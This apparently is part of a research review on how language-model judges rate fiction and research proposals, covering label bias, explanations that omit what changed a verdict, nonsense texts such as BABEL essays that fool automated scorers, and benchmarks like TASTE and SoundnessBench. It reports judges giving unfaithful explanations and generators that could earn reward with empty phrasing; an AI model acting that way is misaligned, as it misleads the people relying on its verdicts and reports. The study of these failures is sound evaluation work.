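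The judge's high scores probably lowered the correlations. It gave the human-written stories an average of 4.9 out of 5 for creativity and 4.8 for surprise, which left little room to rank them. A judge that compared stories in pairs might have done better. The judge also seemed to use different criteria for creativity than people did. People's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and value, whereas the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

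The human ratings were also few, at about 2.2 per story, and more than 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in translation. A 2022 study cited in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), in which three people rated stories on six qualities, suggests how noisy such small sets of ratings can be. The reliability of their average rating, on a scale where 1 means no noise, was 0.56 for complexity but only 0.28 for surprise. Even a perfect measure of surprise could correlate with that average only up to 0.53, the square root of the average's reliability. Noise of this kind could hide a good part of a judge's skill, but it would not reduce a skilled judge's correlation to zero.

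*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.159 between a model judge and human reviewers, but this was for scoring the contribution of papers submitted to a machine learning conference, not fiction. For creative writing, Lu and colleagues used 150 plot synopses by people, labelled creative, and 150 by language models, labelled uncreative. They took Claude 3.7 Sonnet to have judged a synopsis creative if it gave at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the 300 synopses met that threshold, and the model's judgments matched the labels 51% of the time.

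All three were by people, and the low accuracy comes mainly from the strict threshold. The judge's average score was 2.69 for the human synopses and 2.02 for the models'. Given the spread of scores, and assuming they were normally distributed, a randomly chosen human synopsis would outscore a randomly chosen model one about 76% of the time. When Lu and colleagues asked people to pick the more creative example from pairs across their three datasets, their choices matched the labels 73% of the time. The judge could rank the synopses tolerably well, even though its scores were useless as a pass-or-fail test. A more serious weakness is that three evaluations of the same item were consistent only 40% of the time.

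### How far readers agree with each other

Agreement among readers depends heavily on what they are asked. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people labelled 100 stories for properties such as completeness, genre, tone and whether the story followed its prompt. They agreed with each other 91.6% of the time, and a model judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time. These properties are similar to the definite criteria on which strong model judges already match careful people.

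Agreement on overall quality depends heavily on which readers are chosen. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers chose between passages by people and by models. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers.

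When the models had only instructions and examples to work from, the trained readers strongly favoured the human passages, while the general readers favoured the models'. A model judge could not have agreed with both groups, so anyone trying to raise its agreement with readers would have to choose which group it should match.

A kappa of 0.08 also limits how often a judge can match an individual reader. If readers pick each text about equally often, two of them agree 54% of the time. Under the simple model of disagreement used earlier, even a flawless judge would then match any one reader only 64% of the time. Votes and panel scores partly avoid this problem by averaging over people, which is one reason a judge can reach 78% on LitBench.

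Even when readers' judgments are averaged, their disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared pairs of stories and explained their choices. Their agreement was low, and their comments suggest they were looking for different things. For example, one found a story more authentic because a character's actions showed mental turmoil, while another cared more about empathy with loss. But when the difference in quality was clear, all seven chose the same story.

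### From agreement to choosing drafts

The pairs in these tests come from different Reddit users or from 20 different models. Best-of-N selection requires a judge to rank several drafts by one generator, which usually differ less, so none of these accuracy figures measures whether judging is easier than producing.

Fein and colleagues tested a judge trained on Reddit votes by having it rank stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, 64 for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six crowd workers then compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 workers per pair. They preferred the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. With 400 to 520 verdicts, the standard error is at least two points, so the judge probably had some skill.

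The practical gain is smaller than this comparison suggests, because without selection one would get a typical draft, not the worst of 64. If a typical draft is halfway in quality between the worst and the selected story, readers would prefer the selected story to it only about 53% of the time. Noise in the readers' choices could hide a larger improvement. If the crowd workers agreed with each other as little as the general readers did (a kappa of 0.08), the highest-ranked story would truly be better in about 73% of the pairs. If each worker instead picked the better story 87% of the time, the highest-ranked story would be better in 59% of the pairs.

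The 2025 preprint of *LitBench* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on the Reddit pairs but performed at chance on these new stories. So an off-the-shelf judge can agree well with readers about stories written by people but give no measurable help in choosing among a model's drafts.

A judge can also agree with people for poor reasons, since it is easy to choose correctly between two texts by luck. Li and colleagues checked for this on general requests by having GPT-5.5 compare the judges' explanations with human critiques. When they trained their Gemma judge without rewarding good explanations, about 26% of its correct choices came with an explanation that largely missed the human critic's main points. Their full method reduced this to 17%.

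Higher accuracy on fixed pairs of stories also doesn't guarantee a better training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the judges that reasoned first were more accurate on fixed pairs, but the judges that answered immediately gave better results when the researchers used them to train generators. The researchers measured those results with a larger model trained on the same kind of Reddit votes, so it is unknown whether human readers would see the same reversal.

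## Experiments that separate a text's surface from its substance

A judge's rate of agreement with readers doesn't show which features of a text the judge responded to. If better stories also tend to have a richer vocabulary, a judge that responds only to vocabulary will agree with readers fairly often, and so will a judge that responds to plot. The difference between these judges matters once a generator can enrich its vocabulary without improving its plots. An experiment can tell them apart by changing only a story's vocabulary and asking for the verdict again. If the verdict changes, vocabulary caused the change. The reverse experiment keeps the impressive vocabulary and removes the meaning.

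These experiments depend on the change leaving the substance alone, which is hard to ensure. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers before a model graded them. Paraphrasing hardly affected the model's accuracy, typos and filler words reduced it, and swapping in synonyms reduced it most. But a program chose the synonyms, and they sometimes changed an answer's meaning or broke its grammar. In those cases, the grader may have been right to mark the answer down, rather than misled by its wording.

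### The same passage under another author's name

A cleaner method changes only the information presented with a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each in the same style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions better matched the style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the true authors, and some saw the authors swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

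| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The last two columns differ by 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. If a human label never counts against a passage, about one in seven verdicts by people and one in three by models follow the label.

The effect was about as large when Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label that credited an award-winning AI, so it does not depend on Queneau's fame. All 13 models were more sensitive to the labels than the people were on average. In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 styles and judged one another's versions. Swapping the labels raised the share of verdicts for the model-written text from 39.9% to 65.7%. The judges were models available by mid-2025,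 so newer ones may behave differently.

The formula for two draws gives an idea of what such a bias could cost. If a share b of a judge's verdicts follow some feature unrelated to quality, those verdicts are right half the time and add nothing. The gain from choosing between two drafts becomes

(1 − b) × (2p − 1) × 0.564s

where p is the judge's accuracy on the other verdicts. With b at 0.34, the judge loses about a third of its value. The loss would be smaller if the feature mostly decides close pairs, where a wrong choice costs little.

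Authorship labels don't cause this problem in best-of-N selection, because all the drafts have the same author and a developer can leave the labels out. They matter when a judge compares human writing with a model's. Features of the text itself, such as its wording, are a bigger problem for selection because they can differ between drafts.

### Where the label matters most

The effect of the labels varied widely between styles, which the averages don't show. For the passage in Cockney dialect, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs with the true labels and 35 of 39 with the labels swapped. For the "Feminine" style, they chose it in 4 of 39 runs with the true labels and 7 of 39 with the labels swapped. Without labels, the models had chosen GPT-4's "Feminine" version only once in 39 runs, so they already had a firm preference that labels could do little to change. People moved more than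 the models on this style, by about 21 points.

One of the styles is the lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone can check whether a text follows the rule. Wright's translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version 28.9% of the time when it had an AI label and 63.9% when it had a human one. People chose it less often with the human label, 18.2% of the time compared with 38.7% with the AI label. With only about 30 people in each condition, that drop could be due to chance, but the contrast with the models is so large that it probably isn't.

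Judges seem to rely on other information when they cannot tell whether a text meets the standard, which would explain the shift. Language models are poor at tasks that involve individual letters, so some of the judges may have missed the mistakes. GPT-4o Mini's explanation credited the faulty version with leaving out the "e" throughout. But missing the mistakes doesn't explain the shift, because a judge that overlooks them would do so under either label.

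### Explanations that leave out the cause

Developers often ask a judge to explain its verdict, partly so that a person can check the reasons. In the Cockney example, the explanations changed along with the verdicts. With the true labels, models praised Wright's phonetic spelling as a serious attempt at the accent and dismissed GPT-4's version as ordinary English with some slang. With the labels swapped, they called Wright's spelling "nearly incomprehensible" and GPT-4's version natural. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

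Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often judges' explanations mention the information that changed a verdict. They had six models judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They added a sentence about each text after the pair, such as that the first story was written in 2025 and the second in 1950, then swapped the two sentences and asked again. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose a story when it had the favoured label.

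| Judge | Written in 2025, not 1950 | By a human, not a model | By an educated author, not an uneducated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |

Judges also favoured stories by authors described as old. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. The table gives net shifts, in which verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out, so the labels may have affected more verdicts than the figures show.

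Marioriyad and colleagues found an average shift of about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. Explanations mentioned the label about 2% of the time for stories and 10% for factual answers. No explanation of a story verdict mentioned the author's age. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although the label hardly changed its verdicts. An explanation therefore may not show whether a label affected the verdict.

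The instructions may partly explain why the reasons didn't mention the label more often. They called for a verdict followed by a brief reason, so the reason could not have influenced the verdict and had to leave things out. A judge that reasons before choosing might mention the label more often.

Some of the labels may also have been relevant to the factual questions. An expert's answer is more likely to be correct, and a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date, so a judge that cannot check the facts has some reason to use this information. It has less reason to do so with stories, because it can read the whole work, yet the shifts were larger there.

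### Rewording ideas and simplifying prose

Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, studied how much of models' apparent originality comes from the way they phrase their ideas. They gave seven language models and 30 people a version of the Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. They then reworded the models' answers more concisely, keeping the main idea, and had four automatic scoring tools rate the answers for originality. Two of the tools were trained on scored examples, and the other two measured how far an answer's meaning lay from the object in the question.

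In the median comparison, the models' answers scored 1.46 standard deviations above the people's before the rewording and 0.80 above afterwards, so phrasing accounted for about 45% of the advantage. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen model answer would outscore a randomly chosen human one 85% of the time before the rewording and 71% after it. The models' answers also became a little less alike, and the gap in variability between them and the people's answers fell from 0.85 to 0.57 standard deviations.

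The scoring tools are not general-purpose judges, but Llama-3.3-70B's creativity ratings of Reddit stories also followed elaboration most closely. Urban and colleagues tested the effect only by shortening answers, which can remove a detail that made the idea original. Making the people's answers wordier to see whether their scores rose would have been a useful check.

There is some evidence that judges care less about difficult vocabulary than about wordiness. *What is Good?* (2026) removed literary features from texts one at a time and had DeepSeek rate the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the ratings only slightly, while damaging the sentence structure lowered them most, and a second model showed the same pattern for structure. Removing all the features at once lowered the ratings by 5.6 points, less than the sum of the separate drops, probably because the ratings had little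 further to fall.

DeepSeek may have kept its rating high because it recognised some of the works. Even if it recognised none of them, the experiment would not show that a judge is unaffected by impressive words. A judge can rate a good story highly when it is told in plain words and still overrate a bad story that uses rare ones.

### Texts with no meaning

Automated essay scoring is a well-documented case of the second mistake. Testing companies have long used programs to mark student essays. One such program, e-rater, belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020), Perelman describes how it worked. The program estimated the quality of a writer's vocabulary from the length and rarity of the words, and the essay's organisation from the number and length of its parts. It added up such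 measurements, with weights chosen to match the scores human readers had given a large set of essays.

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." BABEL's essays got high scores from all four scoring systems the team could access. Perelman submitted 38 of them to a practice version of the GRE, where the automated scorer e-rater marked them. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the word limit.

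ETS responded by developing a way to detect BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) investigated whether a scoring system could flag these essays without also flagging genuine ones, and in 2023 ETS received a patent on such a detector, *Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*. Perelman objects that no student could use BABEL in an exam, but any student can memorise rare words and pad an essay. He also argues from the 2018 data that the scoring itself had changed little. The new version of e-rater gave mostly 4s to the nonsense essays in one GRE set, and almost all 5s to those for an exercise comparing two sources, probably from an English test for foreign students.

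Mathew, Taher and colleagues found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that GPT and Llama models agreed only weakly with human graders and tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did. This is nearly the opposite of rewarding length, but it is little evidence of how these models would score a long, meaningless essay.

Christoph Heilig of the Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich tested something close to this on fiction in 2026, using OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. An AFP report in The Star, *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote versions that added references to the body, film-noir atmosphere or technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out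 of 10. The most extreme versions were almost meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. In another test, adding nonsense to an argument raised or lowered the models' assessment of it.

The AFP report gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Each step of the experiment also adds literary vocabulary and removes sense at the same time. The results therefore show that meaninglessness did not prevent a high rating, but not which additions raised the rating. This is less surprising given that the judge in Nik Khah and Bahreini's study usually preferred a scrambled story.

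After publishing a similar experiment the previous August, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the model to recognise them. If so, the change had the same weakness as ETS's detector, because a judge that recognises known examples of nonsense can still accept new ones.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

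Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge, told AFP that it is not clear people are very different from the models in Heilig's experiment. Stephen Downes responded similarly to BABEL years earlier, suggesting that the grading programs could be accurately reproducing how professors grade even if the essays were gibberish.

This reply is unconvincing for BABEL. The programs' weights matched human scores on real essays, where long words and long paragraphs tend to accompany good arguments, but the same readers would not necessarily reward the words without the arguments. Cahill and colleagues describe BABEL essays as easy for people to recognise as nonsense. The reply is stronger against Heilig's result, because readers expect some obscurity in literary prose and might enjoy a strange sentence they could not explain. AFP mentions no human ratings of the same texts. Without them, the experiment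 supports the claim that nonsense can earn high marks, but not that a model's taste is stranger than a person's.

Haverals and Martin tested both people and models. People shared the models' bias towards work labelled as human, though their bias was less than half as large, so it does not seem peculiar to machines. The models may have picked it up from human writing. But the people held to the lipogram's rule when the models did not. Haverals and Martin did not ask people to explain their choices, so it is unknown whether their reasons would have changed with the label too. Marioriyad and colleagues did not test people.

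A judge's bias still affects training when people share it, because a generator that can earn points with empty phrases will learn to write them. A shared bias also raises the agreement between the judge and human readers, which makes the judge look better than it is.

Urban and colleagues also found that more than half of the models' originality advantage remained after the rewording, so the models' high scores didn't come only from wordiness. This doesn't establish that the models had better ideas, because the same automatic tools measured the remaining advantage and the reworded answers may still have differed in style from the people's.

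The last reply is that style is part of the substance of literature. A story with damaged sentences is a worse story, so the ratings in *What is Good?* fell for a legitimate reason. Some of the rise in Heilig's experiment may also be legitimate, since three flat sentences about a man in the rain deserve a low mark for literary quality and a little atmosphere could improve them. The reply applies less to the work of Urban and colleagues, whose test calls for ideas, and hardly at all to the experiments with labels, where the texts stayed the same. Authorship can affect how a reader understands a work, but Haverals and Martin asked only which passage better matched a style. Having readers rate every version of Heilig's passage would show when the added words stop improving it for people while the model's score keeps rising.

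## Judging research proposals against expert opinion

Style is part of what makes a story good, but it has little to do with whether a proposed experiment will work. Research judgment is the ability to decide, before any results exist, which proposals are sound and worth pursuing. A proposal is sound if its experiments could test its hypothesis, though a sound proposal may still be too trivial to pursue. Researchers often call this ability taste, which *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) defines more broadly as the intuitions and judgment that guide a researcher's decisions throughout a project.

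Someone choosing a project can't yet see its results, so many tests of research judgment use expert opinion as the reference standard. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no method can identify the most successful research in advance, and that an average of expert scores, settled by a panel, is the closest practical substitute for a correct answer. But experts often disagree sharply, because a score combines a guess about the chance of success with an opinion of what success would be worth. They are also harsher on proposals in their own speciality, so proposals that no specialist reviews have an advantage.

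### Getting researchers to agree

Baig and colleagues built TASTE at Anthropic to test this kind of judgment in AI safety. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, such as what research would help when a defence passes its tests but fails against new attacks. For each question, the same model then wrote 80 proposals, and several rounds of selection, mostly by models, cut these to three. One round favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. This left 135 proposals for 45 questions.

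Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers working on each question. They had about six minutes per proposal and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs for about four more minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Under the simple model of disagreement used earlier, each would match an underlying verdict only about 62% of the time. Discussion alone did not help, since agreement between researchers from different pairs was 49% afterwards. When a researcher was strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the conversations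 seem to have added something that the scores lacked.

The discussions helped partly by correcting mistakes. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the transcripts, and in 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work. Disagreements were harder to resolve when they came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave (23%) or from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21%). The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, though, so its standard error is at least six points, and some of the apparent gain from discussion could be luck.

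For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals to which a strongly confident researcher gave revised scores at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs of proposals for different questions, because too few pairs shared a question. This left 92 pairs, on which the 77% agreement discussed earlier was measured. One researcher labelled 38 of them, so the benchmark leans towards that person's taste.

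### How models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Each model read the researchers' instructions and predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. The models were right 52% of the time on average, ranging from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. They estimated the uncertainty in each model's score at about 10 points either way.

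That uncertainty affects the top score too, because the best of 19 results is likely to be a lucky one. If 19 judges tossed coins for 92 pairs, the best of them would score almost 60% on average. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence that it has some skill. Between the low and maximum settings, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. The ranking of the other models is not very stable. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 51% when predicting a researcher's opinion and 62% when giving its own.

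The gap between 60% and 77% also overstates how far models trail a researcher working alone. The 77% figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, on pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because someone felt sure of the answer. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

When Fable 5 could see the questions, it reached 69% accuracy on the 74 pairs of proposals for different questions but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. The main reason seems to be that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The instructions told reviewers that all the proposals answered well enough and that they should judge the ideas themselves. Yet how well the proposals answered the question drove 42% of the models' explanations for shared-question pairs, compared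 with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the shared-question pairs by an average of 17 points, and raised Fable 5's to 47%.

The eighteen pairs are a tiny sample, but only they resemble best-of-N selection, in which every candidate answers the same prompt. The 69% figure is more relevant to a manager choosing between unrelated projects.

A further test suggests that the models weighted the criteria wrongly in other ways too. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable and which was newer. The models' answers about novelty correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but showed little or no positive correlation with the models' own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12). The models' preferences mostly followed their answers about importance (0.56 to 0.83), which hardly predicted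 the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The same models might therefore judge better if they weighted the criteria differently, but this could only be confirmed on new pairs.

### Approving weak proposals

Choosing the better of two proposals doesn't help when both are bad, so a research agent that runs its own experiments also needs to reject flawed plans before spending money on them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) tests this ability with submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference whose reviewers score soundness separately from novelty and presentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. Proposals counted as strong if the paper's average soundness score was at least 3 and weak if it was 2 or less. Excluding papers in between and those on which the reviewers disagreed left 641 strong proposals and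 458 weak ones. In one weak proposal, the hypothesis was that a different activation function would give a neural network more "individualized" representations, and the main planned test was classifying handwritten digits.

Twelve models judged every proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment, and the strict prompt told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

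| Prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Strong proposals approved | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

Under the standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. The strict prompt cut this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.2% of the strong ones. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of strong proposals recognised and the share of weak ones rejected, barely changed, so the strict prompt raised the threshold for approval without making the models better at telling strong proposals from weak ones.

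Individual models varied more. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced accuracy, 69.6% under the standard prompt, but it rejected every proposal under the strict one. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 62.7% to 69.3% under the strict prompt, though this may only reflect a better-placed threshold rather than better discrimination. If a model's impressions of strong and weak proposals follow two bell curves of equal width, its approval rates for the two groups determine how often it would rank a strong proposal above a weak one. Opus 4.6 would do so 83% of the time based on its standard rates and 76% based on its strict ones, so by this estimate strictness did not improve its discrimination either. GPT-5.4's standard rates give 77%. The best models may therefore be more useful for ranking proposals than for approving them, at least when the difference in quality is large. Ho and colleagues had removed the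 middling proposals, which would be harder to rank.

The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, so some of the "weak" proposals may have looked sound before the results were known. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. Their balanced accuracy was 63% with that prompt and 59% with the strict one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did best, at about 72% under the standard prompt.

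The published percentages also allow a rough comparison between the models and human researchers, which Ho and colleagues do not make. The researchers seem to have agreed with the reviewers' labels on about 80% of the 327 proposals. Their balanced accuracy against those labels is 75%, by the same scoring used for the models. On the same proposals, with the standard prompt, the average model scored 59% and the best one, Sonnet 4.6, scored 69%. The researchers erred in the opposite direction from the models, rejecting about 42% of the proposals that reviewers had found sound and approving only 8% of the unsound ones.

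Some simple rules did as well as the average model. Sorting the proposals by length alone correctly identified 58.5% of the weak ones and 63.3% of the strong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 60.9%. Counting the planned experiments gave 58%, and counting the stated risks gave 55%. The rules had an advantage because Ho and colleagues set each cut-off from the averages of the strong and weak groups. They point out that the rules reject too many strong proposals while the models approve too many weak ones, so the models can't just be measuring length. That is a fair point, but the average model's approval was still no more informative than the proposal's length.

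Models can detect gross flaws. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 strong proposals with ones from another field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But a model may approve a proposal with a smaller flaw even when it mentions the flaw. One weak proposal promised a more efficient way to process speech but listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 rated the omission as important but approved the proposal. Searching earlier research did not solve the problem. ScholarEval, a system that does this before scoring an idea, reached a balanced accuracy of 54% at its best cut-off, compared with 58% for the strict prompt on the same proposals.

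### Choosing between proposals from different systems

TASTE has few pairs, and its labels come from a handful of people. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons from 105 computer science researchers. Fourteen models and ten versions of research agents wrote proposals from the same material, the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published paper. In each comparison, the researchers chose the proposal they would rather invest time and resources in, without knowing which system had written it.

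The 14 models judged the same pairs and agreed with the researchers' choices 65% of the time on average, ranging from 59.5% for GPT-4o to 72.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A preference for longer proposals explains little of the disagreement. When both proposals came from systems of similar strength, the models chose the longer one 58.9% of the time and the researchers chose it 55.8% of the time.

It is hard to say how a second researcher would have done. Researchers who judged the same pair agreed 56.8% of the time, which would put every model ahead of them. But Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.61. With two equally common verdicts, that would mean researchers agreed on about 80% of the pairs. The handling of ties may explain some of the discrepancy, but neither figure is a reliable benchmark until someone accounts for it.

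The models probably scored higher here than on TASTE partly because the pairs were easier to judge. Based on the ratings, the best system's proposal would beat the worst system's about 97% of the time. Many of the poor proposals were short and generic, whereas all of TASTE's proposals came from one carefully filtered generator.

The same caution applies to two recent studies in which model judges look about as good as experts. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals by nine systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. But an average is less noisy than one person's scores, so a third expert of the same reliability would correlate with that average at about 0.63. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas by six systems, with a correlation of 0.57 between experts. GPT-6 Astra correlated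 with the experts at 0.59, equivalent to putting about 70% of pairs in the same order if the scores follow bell curves. It agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness, where the experts also agreed least.

As in the earlier studies, model judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews, found that two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time even on qualities where they matched experts poorly. It attributes this to a preference for polish that models share.

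### Proposing compared with judging

Even mediocre judging could be better than the proposing it is meant to improve. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, then compared the models' proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. A language model checked whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, motivation, approach and research plan, with more weight on the rarer matches. Human papers seldom match one another either, so Zhong and colleagues used the rate at which they do as the human level. The models reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited. They found the same problems as researchers far more often than the same approaches.

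Matching what researchers did is a poor measure of quality by itself. Llama 4 Scout's proposals matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from human reviewers. The 11 reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told their source. On a 100-point scale, the proposals trailed the papers by 4 points on presentation, 11 on soundness, 12 on feasibility and 20 on expected success. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly above the papers on soundness but 9 points below them on expected success. The comparison favours the papers, because researchers tend not to publish projects that fail. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which may have influenced their scores.

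A model that writes good research proposals does not necessarily judge them well. In *Ideation Arena*, GPT-5.1 wrote the best proposals of the 14 models but ranked ninth as a judge, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked ninth as a writer and first as a judge. Across all 14, the rank correlation between writing and judging ability is about 0.06.

TASTE shows a similar gap between producing and judging. The researchers gave Opus 4.6's filtered proposals a 3 or higher about half the time, where a 3 meant an idea a research fellow might plausibly pitch. As a judge of these proposals, Opus 4.6 scored 45%, indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues also hand-picked two of 40 proposals by an earlier system and entered them in a real selection round. One came last and the other 37th of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them.

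None of these studies measured the checking advantage by having a judge select from one generator's proposals and asking experts about the result. TASTE allows a rough estimate, because the researchers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.94 points on the five-point scale. By the formula for two draws, a judge that was right 60% of the time would raise the expected score by about a tenth of a point when choosing between two proposals. The true gain is probably smaller, because part of that spread is disagreement between researchers, and Fable 5 was right less than 60% of the time on proposals that shared a question.

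Selection may also help least with feasibility, the proposals' main weakness. Zhong and colleagues' reviewers doubted that the models' ideas would succeed, and the experts in Goel and colleagues' study doubted that their trained model's plans were feasible. In *Ideation Arena*, the judges agreed with researchers on feasibility only 58% of the time, less than on any other quality. Researchers also agreed with each other least about feasibility, so some of the judges' disagreement with them is due to noise in the labels.

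## Judging research ideas against what happened later

Experts who read a proposal can only guess at its results. Once someone has done the research, the actual result can serve as the reference standard, so a judge can be counted as right where the experts were wrong. Past results also supply thousands of training labels, far more than a panel of reviewers could.

Each kind of outcome is an incomplete measure of an idea's quality, though. A benchmark score shows which method worked better but not whether the problem was worth solving. A citation count depends on both the paper's merit and the popularity of its subject. Running the experiment comes closest to settling whether an idea works, but it is expensive, and a good idea can fail because it was implemented poorly. Most recorded outcomes also come from published papers, so they leave out projects that researchers abandoned.

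### Benchmark results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model can predict which of two methods will do better on a set of benchmarks. The two methods in each pair had been compared in the same conference paper, and the winner was the one that did better on more benchmarks. One pair, for example, was two ways to get around a language model's safety training. A model wrote the descriptions of the methods and was told to leave out the results. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. The system could also search earlier papers.

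After this training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner 77% of the time. Without it, GPT-4.1 scored 52% with the same search tool, and o3, a reasoning model, did about as well. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but they showed each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order. Tossing a coin each time would score 25% under this rule. If GPT-4.1's verdict changed on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of the rest. The untrained model may therefore have had some skill that its inconsistency hid.

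Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP) judged 45 of the harder pairs. Five of them judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. The difference is only seven pairs (29 against 22), so it could be partly luck. The experts seem to have been close to guessing. Counting only the best expert on each of the five topics raised their accuracy to 60%, but with about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would average 69%.

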